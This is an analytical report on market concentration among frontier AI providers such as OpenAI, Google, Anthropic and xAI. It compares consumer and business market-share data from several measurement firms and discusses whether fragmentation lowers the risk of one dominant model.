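# Market Concentration Among Frontier AI Providers, and Whether Fragmentation Lowers the Risk of One Dominant Model

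## The providers, the products and three kinds of dominance

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft letters, repair computer code, summarise court filings and answer questions about tax. Models do not stay at the frontier for long. In 2023 the leading model was GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. By October 2026 the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was comparing OpenAI's newer Astra with Fable and Opus, from its rival Anthropic, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

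Providers are the few companies that develop such models and sell or give access to them. They must pay for training, the long computation that fixes a model's internal settings, before the first customer pays anything. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind one Google model of 2023. Answering a question afterwards costs very little. In September 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write, so a thousand-token answer cost about a cent. High upfront costs and low later ones favour the provider with the most customers, so economists began to ask early on whether this market would end up with a single seller.

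### How a model reaches its users

Most people encounter frontier models through assistants, which are consumer products such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic). Assistants usually have a free version and a monthly subscription with higher limits. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investment firm InterCapital, lists Claude's basic paid plan at $20 a month and the larger one at $100 to $200.

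Companies can buy access for their whole staff, or sign a contract that reserves a fixed amount of computing capacity at a fixed rate. They can also use the API, which lets their own software call the provider's model. A shop's customer-service program, for example, sends a customer's question to the provider's computers, receives an answer and shows it under the shop's own name. The shop pays by the token, with no minimum commitment. According to InterCapital, the API is Anthropic's largest channel by revenue, and the most important product built on it is Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software from a programmer's command line.

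Models also reach people through other products. Google put its own into Gmail and its document editor, while Microsoft built much of its AI offering on OpenAI's GPT-4 series. A person can therefore use an OpenAI model every working day without opening ChatGPT.

The channel matters for competition because it affects how easily a customer can leave. Korinek and Vipra point out that a flat monthly fee discourages people from signing up with a second provider, since a second subscription adds little to the first. Paying by the token does not have this effect, and a business can send half its requests to another provider tomorrow. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts this freedom with Anthropic's long-term obligations to cloud companies, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Switching can still be difficult, because a company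 that has built its whole product around one model's behavior may have to rebuild part of it.

### Who the providers are

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for computing, with Microsoft as its main investor. It earns money from ChatGPT subscriptions, business customers and API fees, and more recently from advertising. *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), from the Russian news site Monavista Daily, reports that about 17% of active users see adverts.

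Google develops Gemini in its Google DeepMind unit. The company sells subscriptions and API access, but most of its income comes from advertising, so it can afford to add Gemini at no charge to products that people already use. It also designs its own AI chips.

Former OpenAI employees who disliked that company's commercial turn founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI. Businesses supply more than 80% of its revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and that revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

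Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok model ranked third on a widely used leaderboard. xAI sells subscriptions to Grok. Korinek and Vipra write that by 2024 xAI was training its models on data from X, the social network (formerly Twitter) that Musk took over in 2022.

Meta makes its money from advertising, so it could give away its Llama models. Beginning in 2023, it released them as open-weight models, which meant anyone could download the trained parameters and run them. Korinek and Vipra add that Meta entered late, that its first Llama was clearly behind the frontier, and that releasing it for free was the only way to make it relevant.

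The best-known open-weight developers are now Chinese. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, and Moonshot AI with Kimi. They charge for running the models on their own servers, and Alibaba also sells cloud computing that customers use to run them. Goldstein and Salib's essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) describes open developers like these as fast followers, whose models would have been at the frontier had they come out six months earlier. The lag can be shorter. In July 2026, Axios reported that Kimi K3 beat American frontier systems on several benchmarks (*Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

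### From one leader to fourteen companies

The market looked very different three years earlier. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, September 2023) described one clear leader, OpenAI, which had the strongest model, GPT-4, and the most successful product, ChatGPT. Google came close on capability, and Anthropic was a smaller third. Behind them, many weaker models competed, many of them free. Vipra and Korinek expected that competition to continue, but thought the very top of the market tended towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two could.

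A year later the same two researchers counted 14 companies with models above the original GPT-4. They used LMSYS, a public leaderboard where people give two models the same request and choose the better answer. The site turns these choices into scores that work like chess ratings. In September 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 1316 and Google's 1300, which gave OpenAI's about a 52% chance of winning a comparison between them. Against the model from Meta, in fifth place, its chance was 57%. The original GPT-4 scored 1186, so OpenAI's best model would beat it about 68% of the time. All five leading labs had released or updated their top model within the previous three months.

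The count of 14 uses a fixed bar, a model from March 2023, so a company that cleared it eighteen months later had not necessarily caught up with the leaders. Spending also remained more concentrated than the scores. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, whose products ran on the same GPT-4 series, received 30%. Google received 7%. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra still saw a significant OpenAI lead in users and revenue. They called the competition fierce but remained worried about concentration, and they spent much of the paper on how that competition might end.

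### The claim, and the words it depends on

Since then the customers have spread out too. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported the drop in June 2026, when ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users. Anthropic had already passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Figures like these may not be enough to predict the future market. Mouhsine (2026), in the headline of *ChatGPT's market share falls below 50% for the first time*, also asked whether the AI race was becoming truly competitive. Many observers think it is, and that a world with one dominant model has therefore become less likely.

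The best-known version of that conclusion predates the fall below 50% and rests on different evidence. In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote a long post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval. Sacks noted that the leading models scored alike on benchmarks, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that five large American firms were competing hard. He concluded that no monopoly had put all power in one entity's hands, and that no model was improving itself so fast as to leave the others behind. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarized the post as saying that fear of one all-dominating model "now looks far-fetched". Sacks was more careful than that, allowing that the race could change and that the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended.

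Whether the newer share figures support such conclusions depends on what they measure. A market share is one provider's fraction of a total, which can be visits, users, spending or tokens. A provider with many free users can lead on visits and trail on spending, so a share means very little unless the total is stated. Vipra and Korinek used website visits in 2023 and spending in 2024, so their figures for the two years do not form a trend.

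Multi-homing, the use of two or more providers at the same time, also makes market shares harder to interpret. Suppose ten people all use ChatGPT, and four of them then install Gemini as well. ChatGPT's share of the two apps' combined user count falls from 100% to 71% (ten out of fourteen), even though nobody has left and ChatGPT may be as busy as before. The fall does reflect a real change, because four people now have an alternative on their phones.

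A market is more fragmented when use is spread over more providers, or more evenly over the same ones. A market split 80%, 10% and 10% among three providers is less fragmented than one split 40%, 30% and 30%. Regulators use an index that reflects both the number of providers and how evenly they share the market.

### What "dominant" can mean

In 2023, GPT-4 came close to being dominant in all three senses. OpenAI led in sales, a large part of the industry's paid products ran on its model, and no rival had anything clearly as good. That may be why people still use one word for all three, though they can occur separately.

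One kind of dominance is market power, the ability to keep prices above cost, or quality below what rivals would force, without losing customers. Suppose a provider spends $2 to process a million tokens and charges $10. That price will last only if customers can't get equally good answers elsewhere for, say, $3, in which case the provider has market power. Vipra and Korinek list the usual results as higher prices, less use than would be best for society, and weaker incentives to improve the product. They add that a monopolist's lower output may be a benefit if wide use of a model does harm that its users don't pay for, such as safety problems.

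Share data bear directly on only this one of the three situations, and even here they suggest market power without proving it. Goldstein and Salib distinguish two ways to look for market power. Investigators can examine what has already happened, such as whether prices rose after a merger, or reason from the structure of the market, such as its costs and barriers to entry. Shares are evidence about structure. A seller with 30% of the market whose customers are stuck may have more power than a seller with 60% whose customers would all leave after a price rise.

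Dominance can also mean shared dependence, where so many people and firms rely on one model, or on the same inputs behind several models, that a single failure hits all of them. Vipra and Korinek call this homogenization and describe three ways it could go wrong. Products built on a model inherit its errors, which may go unnoticed until the products are in use. The provider can cut off access, and businesses that depend on it may not survive. An attacker can tamper with the training data, damaging every version that other firms have adapted from the model.

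Shares by brand are a poor guide to this kind of risk. The spending figures for 2023 listed OpenAI and Microsoft as separate sellers with 39% and 30%, but a serious fault in GPT-4 could have affected customers of both. Brand shares also leave out chips and cloud computing, which lie further upstream. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Five AI providers with 20% of their market each could all stall because of a problem at one shared supplier. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, warns that the large technology companies' stakes in one another could let one firm's failure spread to the rest. Goldstein and Salib leave chips, cloud computing and electricity out of their essay because they regard them as separate markets, so even if their case against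 natural monopoly is entirely right, it does not show that providers depend less on the same suppliers.

Finally, "dominant" can describe a runaway lead, in which one developer is so far ahead in capability that rivals cannot catch up. Korinek and Vipra explain how this could happen. AI models already do part of the programming and research behind new ones, so a lab with better in-house models builds its next model sooner, and that model speeds up the one after it. The gap widens with every round as long as further progress does not become difficult too quickly. They trace the extreme case, a model that improves itself with no human help, to a 1965 essay by the mathematician I. J. Good, who called the result an "intelligence explosion".

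Sacks argued in 2025 that the bunching of benchmark scores counted against this picture. The bunching is evidence against an existing lead among released models, but weaker evidence against a future lead, which the companies are trying to gain. Mowshowitz interprets the Anthropic prospectus to mean that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Market share would be a late sign of success, because a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories has no customers and so no market share. Its owner could pull away from the others while the published shares were still evening out.

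## Shares of consumer assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The longest public series on consumer use is based on visits to the assistants' websites. The web traffic company Similarweb estimates the visits, and the marketing firm Momentic converts them into shares each month. A visit is one session on the site, however many questions the person asks. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) covers seven assistants from February 2025 to October 2026, the latest full month in the series. The table gives each assistant's percentage of worldwide visits to all seven.

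| Assistant | Feb 2025 | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5 | 79.0 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 56.6 |
| Gemini | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 27.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
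| Perplexity | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

ChatGPT still had 78% to 79% in the summer of 2025. Over the next nine months it lost about 24.5 points, reaching a low of 53.7% in May 2026. Gemini gained most of that share. Its visits began climbing steeply around September 2025, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026). Claude's visits stayed low until February 2026, then more than doubled in a month, from 290 million to 614 million.

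After May the trend partly reversed, and much of the commentary on ChatGPT's decline was written before then. ChatGPT's share rose for four months, to 57.4% in September. Gemini's share peaked at 28.6% in June and has fallen every month since. Claude's visits stayed at roughly a billion a month from May to September, then rose 24% in October, which pushed ChatGPT's share down to 56.6%. Overall, ChatGPT has recovered about 3 of the 25 points it lost.

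ChatGPT's own traffic hardly changed, with 6.17 billion visits in October 2025 and 6.05 billion a year later, while total visits to the seven assistants grew 27%. Its share fell because its rivals grew, and it recovered over the summer partly because Gemini and four smaller assistants lost traffic.

### How Similarweb arrives at a visit

Only the providers know their exact traffic. According to the OECD.AI team's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), Similarweb tracks the browsing of a panel of millions of people, adds data that some websites share with it, and uses a model to estimate the rest. The marketing agency Graphite tested these estimates in *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* by comparing Similarweb's figures for eight websites' search traffic with the sites' own records. Worldwide, the correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.99, with a median of 0.83, where 1 means the two series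 rise and fall in perfect step. This is decent evidence that Similarweb gets the direction of a trend right, but little evidence that its traffic levels are accurate. None of the eight sites was a chatbot, so a change of a percentage point or less in a chatbot's share could easily be noise.

The bigger problem is that counts of website visits leave out more of some assistants' use than others'. They exclude phone apps, which accounted for 38% of ChatGPT's users, 31% of Gemini's and 29% of Claude's in the United States in May 2026, with people who use both the app and the website counted twice. They also exclude use inside other products. Google builds Gemini into Android phones and its Workspace office software, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows, its Edge browser and Microsoft 365.

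The table omits Meta AI because Meta puts it inside its social apps, which leaves no separate site for Momentic to count. Momentic also excludes the big Chinese-language assistants, including ByteDance's Doubao. Adding any of these assistants would lower every share in the table.

Pew Research Center asked American adults in February which chatbots they ever use (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). ChatGPT came first with 44% and Gemini second with 24%, much as in the web data. Copilot had 17%, Meta AI 14% and Claude 6%, though the survey came just before Claude's surge. The question doesn't distinguish people who tried a chatbot once from people who use it constantly. Still, Copilot gets only 1.1% of American web visits to the seven assistants, despite its 17% in the survey.

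Even a small difference in method can produce an implausible trend. Statcounter, another firm often cited in the press, put ChatGPT's share at 80.48% in September 2026 and 51.58% in October, while Similarweb's series moved by less than a point in the same month. Momentic attributes this to Statcounter measuring how often each assistant sends people to other websites, which favours assistants that cite many links. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, has a 15% share on that measure, and Claude has 2.3%.

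### Counting people instead of visits

The June 2026 headlines about ChatGPT falling below 50%, including Hale's, referred to its share of users. Its share of web visits has never been below half. The user figures come from Sensor Tower, which estimates how many different people use each assistant in a month through its app or website. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) dates the drop below 50% to March. By the end of May, according to figures that Digital Applied (2026) took from the report, ChatGPT had a 46.4% share (about 1.1 billion users), Gemini 27.7% (about 662 million) and Claude 10.3% (about 245 million). ChatGPT's share was 18.9 points lower than in December 2024.

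Dividing each assistant's user count by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in all three cases. That total probably adds together the users of every assistant, so someone who uses three is counted three times. If so, ChatGPT's share could have fallen solely because more people were using several assistants, and its own audience was still growing as its share fell.

Similarweb's data contain the same split. For September 2026, Momentic lists 492.6 million unique visitors to ChatGPT's website, 313.1 million to Gemini's and 119 million to Claude's. With four smaller assistants included, and people counted once for each site they visited, ChatGPT had about 48% of visitors, close to Sensor Tower's number. It had a larger share of visits to the same sites that month, 57.4%, because its visitors came back more often. They returned 12 times on average, against 8.4 times for Gemini's visitors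 and 8.5 for Claude's.

The OECD.AI team's estimate is the cleanest count of people because it removes double counting. The team counted each person who visited ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in a given month once, then divided the total by the population. The average across the countries studied rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. These figures can't be converted into market shares, but they show that the audience grew by more than half while ChatGPT's share was falling, so rivals could gain many users without taking any from ChatGPT. The team left out other chatbots because it found that people who use them almost always use one of these three as well.

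Their method has the usual gaps, since it covers only websites and only 37 countries that work together on AI policy, not including China. Its estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is 27%. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, got just under 33% by asking people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used generative AI in the past three months. Countries that rank high on one measure tend to rank high on the other (a correlation of 0.63).

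OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July. Weekly and monthly counts aren't comparable, since a person who opens an app twice a month is always in the monthly count but in the weekly count only half the time. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimates that ChatGPT's monthly figure is roughly 1.3 times its weekly one, which would make it nearly 1.6 billion, or 1.6 times Gemini's. ChatGPT's lead in web visits is larger, at 2.3 times Gemini's. Each company also chooses its own definition of a user. Momentic found no current figure for Claude.

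### The phone apps

App data are the most erratic measure of share. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (February 2026) estimates that ChatGPT's share of daily app users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. These figures appear to cover only the US, since EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* describes Gemini's share that way ("DAU" stands for daily active users). Grok had 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). It drew only 3.5% of web visits in January 2026.

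By August the order below ChatGPT had changed. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), published in September, puts Meta AI second in the United States with 17.7%, Gemini third with 17.2% and Claude at 14.4%. Claude had 1.3% in December and 16.6% in July. Gemini's apparent loss of eight points since January may not be real. In January, all apps other than ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had a combined 14.3%, less than Meta AI alone had in August. Either Meta AI grew very quickly in those seven months or Apptopia began counting it partway through, which would have immediately lowered every other app's share. Apptopia doesn't claim that Gemini has fewer users than Meta AI, because people reach Gemini in many ways besides the app.

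US counts also make Claude's share look larger than it is worldwide. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), a study of worldwide app data by the consultancy Charles River Associates, puts Claude below 0.5% of the mobile market in December 2025.

Graphite adds website visits to app sessions, a session being one stretch of using the app, and this gives OpenAI a much larger share than any measure above. According to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of about 76 billion visits and sessions across six assistants in September 2026. No rival reached 10%. ChatGPT's share fell on this measure too, from 89% in late 2025, though Graphite's earlier study left out DeepSeek.

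Website visits make up only about a tenth of ChatGPT's total in this count, so the result depends mostly on app data, which Graphite says it could not check. Adding visits to app sessions also gives extra weight to assistants used on phones, mainly ChatGPT, because several glances at a website within half an hour count as one visit, while several glances at an app may count as several sessions. Graphite's chief executive discloses that the agency benefits if AI use looks large, because it sells services that help companies appear in AI answers.

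| What the measure counts | Source | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, worldwide | Similarweb, in Momentic | Sep 2026 | 57.4% | 25.6% | 9.8% |
| Web visitors, worldwide | Calculated from Momentic | Sep 2026 | 48% | 30% | 12% |
| App and web users, worldwide | Sensor Tower, in Digital Applied | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Daily app users, US | Apptopia | Jan 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | not given |
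| Web visits plus app sessions, worldwide | Graphite, in EconoTimes | Sep 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

ChatGPT leads on all of these measures, with shares ranging from under half to over four fifths. Its share is higher in measures of activity than in measures of how many people use it. Other evidence on activity is consistent with this. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek took nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025 and Gemini users about 11, though Gemini's figure had more than doubled since March. Many people now have a second assistant, but these figures suggest that they still use the first for most of what they do.

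### Differences between countries

The worldwide shares average over very different national markets. In the United States, ChatGPT had 62.9% of web visits in October 2026, Gemini 16.5% and Claude 14.8%, which put Claude only 33 million visits behind Gemini. In Australia, Claude was already ahead of Gemini in September, by 15.5% to 12.5%.

Gemini leads in only one of the 19 countries in Momentic's data, Italy, where it had 44.8% to ChatGPT's 43.5% in September. Gemini comes close in Vietnam and Turkey. In the UK, ChatGPT has 68.2% and Gemini 14.3%.

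In China, DeepSeek has 73.2% of visits to the same seven assistants, ChatGPT 17.7% and Gemini 5.5%. Momentic leaves out Doubao and other domestic products that are larger there than DeepSeek, so these figures cover only a minority of Chinese users and can't establish whether one company dominates the country. Russia is the other large exception, with DeepSeek at 32.1% of visits, compared with 1.0% in the United States.

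### Why the shares moved

Similarweb attributes Gemini's rise to placement. Google could put Gemini in front of people who already used its search engine, phones and office software, and the upturn in September 2025 coincided with a push to do this in search. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in* attributes the rise to better products, namely the Gemini 3 model and the Nano Banana Pro image generator. Both explanations fit the same few months, and monthly totals can't distinguish between them.

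Two pieces of evidence suggest that placement explains at least part of Gemini's gain. First, Gemini's share ranges from 12.5% in Australia to 44.8% in Italy, and a better model should be better in both countries, although language and price could also explain some of the difference. Second, Copilot's American visits roughly doubled between February and the spring of 2026, from 21.5 million to more than 40 million a month, but about two thirds of those visits ended after a single page. Momentic's interpretation is that another Microsoft product was sending people there. If Google's links work similarly, some of Gemini's gain in visits did not reflect more use. Its decline since June could also have come from a change in placement, such as a moved button.

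Claude's growth seems to come more from people choosing it. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that paid links brought in less than half a percent of its visits, while 73.6% came directly from people who typed the address or had it saved. The share of new users still active after six months rose from 25% to 45%. The low share of paid visits rules out search advertising as the main cause of the growth, but not other advertising, because someone who sees a television commercial and then types in the address is also a direct visitor. EMARKETER reports that Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials in February raised Claude's daily users by 11%. Claude then passed ChatGPT in American iPhone downloads after the US government blacklisted Anthropic, which gave it a great deal of free publicity. Both events fit the timing of the surge in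 March, but they were too close together to tell how much each contributed.

People most often attribute changes in share to new models, but the evidence is mixed. Claude's jump in October followed three releases in 16 days, and its weekday visits rose from about 43 million to about 49 million over the month, which suggests more than a brief burst of curiosity. But OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, and ChatGPT's visits rose only 2% in October, less than in the same month a year earlier. Charles River Associates studied launches from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that they mostly attracted people who were new to AI assistants, with little sign that they drew users away from rivals.

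Advertising did not drive people away from ChatGPT in large numbers. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) found an advert in roughly 26% of ChatGPT's responses, but ChatGPT's visits never fell much, and its share rose from May to September while the adverts were running. Over about the same period, the proportion of visits that ended after one page fell from 33.5% to 24.0%, the lowest of the seven assistants. ChatGPT might have grown faster without adverts, but these data can't show whether it would have.

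## Shares among business customers

Web traffic shows little about how businesses use AI models, since much of that use goes through the API. The evidence comes instead from surveys, payment records and the providers' own accounts. Most of it now puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, whereas in the consumer market Claude is a distant third. But one prominent survey puts OpenAI well ahead, and the sources that put Anthropic first give different dates for when it took the lead, from mid-2025 to spring 2026.

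### Two investors' surveys

The most quoted figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo's estimates for 2023 were 50% for OpenAI, 12% for Anthropic and 7% for Google. Its 2024 report put OpenAI at 34% and Anthropic at 24% (quoted in Willison, 2024).

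Menlo changed its definition of share between its July and December reports, so these numbers are not a single series. In July 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) gave Anthropic 32% and OpenAI 25%, based on a survey of 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies. Respondents estimated how much of their AI work ran on each model, and Menlo gave more weight to bigger applications. According to a footnote, the result is a share of production use (software in actual service, as opposed to trials), "not spend". For the December report, Menlo asked 495 American decision-makers much the same thing, then compared the answers with published financial figures and presented the result as approximate dollars.

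The two definitions can give quite different shares. If two models each do half of a company's work and one costs twice as much per token, that one has 50% of use and 67% of spending. Anthropic's rise from 32% to 40% in five months and OpenAI's apparent recovery from 25% to 27% may therefore partly reflect the change in definition. Menlo also gives OpenAI's 2023 share as 50% in both reports, once as a share of use and once as a share of spending. Unless the two were equal that year, one of the comparisons is wrong. OpenAI's long decline is too large for the change in definition to explain, but the smaller movements within 2025 don't mean much.

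Anthropic's accounts, which became public ten months later, allow a check on Menlo's dollar estimate. Menlo put spending on model APIs in 2025 at $12.5 billion, which makes Anthropic's 40% share $5 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $1.4 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). By the end of the year, it was earning $750 million a month, or $9 billion a year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The fourth quarter therefore can't have added much more than $2.2 billion, so revenue for the whole year was about $4.9 billion at most, including consumer subscriptions, which Menlo's category leaves out. Menlo's estimate was too high for the calendar year, either for the market or for Anthropic's share,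 though it could fit the faster pace of December.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their companies' spending on models. In both surveys, the company that the investor had backed came first. The two estimates of OpenAI's share are 29 percentage points apart, which is too large a difference to be explained by chance in who answered. In a simple yes-or-no poll, the margin of error is about ten points with 100 respondents and about four with 495.

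The two estimates differ partly because Menlo's shares cover only the API and leave out the assistants that companies buy for their staff. Menlo valued that market at $7.2 billion in 2025 and listed ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot as its leaders. Chief information officers probably count these licences as spending on AI models. But even if OpenAI had received all $7.2 billion, its share of the two markets together would have been 54%, slightly below the 56%. Microsoft and Anthropic took some of that money, so the two surveys must also have covered different kinds of companies or weighted their answers differently.

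Anthropic's lead in Menlo's data also depends heavily on programming, where Menlo estimates its share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%. This lead does not necessarily mean that companies dropped OpenAI. In the July survey, only 11% of respondents had switched providers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing. API spending had more than doubled in about six months, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion, so a provider could take the lead mostly by winning new work.

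### Counting the companies that pay

Ramp, an American company that handles corporate cards and expenses, uses a more direct source, its customers' payments. Its AI Index gives the percentage of the more than 85,000 U.S. businesses on its platform that pay each AI provider in a given month. Any payment counts, whether for subscriptions or tokens, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. A firm with one $20 Claude plan therefore counts as much as a firm with a million-dollar API bill.

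OpenAI led Anthropic by 35.8% of firms to 14.3% in October 2025 (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*). Anthropic reached 19.5% in January (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*) and overtook OpenAI in April, by 34.4% to 32.3% (Ramp, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*). It was still ahead in June (Ramp, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*) and August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026). The September figures are in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), and the latest, for October, are in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

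| Month | Pay OpenAI | Pay Anthropic | Pay for any AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 44.8% | Ramp |
| Jan 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 46.8% | Ramp |
| Apr 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | 50.6% | Ramp |
| Jun 2026 | 39.5% | 42.4% | not given | Ramp |
| Aug 2026 | 39.8% | 43.8% | not given | Ramp |
| Sep 2026 | 40.6% | 43.8% | 55.9% | SaaStr |
| Oct 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | 56.8% | Kharazian |

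These figures are adoption rates, and they overlap because many firms pay more than one provider. In October, 44.8% of firms paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI. Among the firms that paid for AI, about 79% paid Anthropic and 71% paid OpenAI, which adds up to 150%. In the spring, 52% of firms using either provider paid both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Unlike market shares, adoption rates can all rise at once, and both providers' rates have risen since June.

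Ramp's April figures showed that more firms were paying Anthropic than OpenAI, which is compatible with OpenAI earning more from fewer firms. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) reported that the data showed Anthropic selling more AI to businesses than OpenAI, which confuses the number of customers with sales.

There also seems to be a break in the series. The June edition reported that OpenAI had slipped by 0.1 points and Anthropic had gained 1.4, so in May they must have been at about 39.6% and 41.0%, each roughly seven points above April. It seems likelier that Ramp changed its sample or its method of recognising payments than that several thousand firms on Ramp signed up with both companies in one month. Anthropic's lead is safer to compare, and it has stayed between 1.4 and 4.2 points since April.

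Ramp counted only 4.5% of its firms as paying Google for AI in January, while Menlo put Google's share of API spending at 21% a month earlier. Ramp can count only payments it can identify as being for AI. A company that gets Gemini as part of Google's office software makes no separate payment for it, and one that uses Gemini through Google's cloud service may receive a single bill that also covers storage and databases. This is probably the main reason Ramp's figure for Google is so low. The other two providers could also be undercounted. Nolan reports from the prospectus that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of those purchases may appear on a card statement as payments to Amazon.

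Ramp's customers are also unusual companies. In April, 50.6% of them paid for AI. A US Census Bureau survey of a representative sample of American businesses found that 19.8% had used AI in the two weeks it asked about, in a period ending on May 3. If the two groups were alike, the Census figure should be higher, because it includes free tools, which Ramp can't see. Ramp's clients lean towards startups and technology firms, where Claude's strength in programming matters most. The index is therefore good evidence that Anthropic overtook OpenAI among such firms, but weak evidence about hospitals, retailers or businesses outside the United States.

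A third company, Musk's xAI (which Ramp now lists as SpaceXAI), is gaining share. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put it at 4% of firms in July. By October it had 6.3%, after a gain of 2.2 points that month, twice Anthropic's. Kharazian expects a three-way race and more pressure on prices, but xAI's share is still too small to confirm that.

### Which companies spend the money

Anthropic's lead in Ramp's data is much larger when measured in dollars. According to SaaStr, it received 60.5% of what firms on Ramp spent on tokens in the week to October 23. Unlike the adoption rates, this figure is a true market share, though it leaves out subscriptions.

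A very small group of firms determines each provider's share of business spending. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm overall spent $16.32. At those rates, one heavy spender with 100 employees spends as much as about 600 median firms of the same size. Most of the heavy spenders are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, so their budgets can rise and fall together. If a few hundred of them left Anthropic for OpenAI, Anthropic would keep its lead in the number of customers but could lose its lead in dollars.

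Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. This spending has little to do with how most office workers use AI, and it favours the provider with the best programming tool. Customer service's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks this work suits cheaper and faster models. If he is right, a shift in what businesses use AI for could change which provider leads, even if no engineers switch.

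Ramp revises these estimates, sometimes by a lot. It first put July spending in the top 1% at about $7,400 per employee. A month later, it raised the figure to $8,000 as late transactions arrived, then to $9,873 in the next edition. The most recent month is always the least complete, so a reported dip can shrink or disappear.

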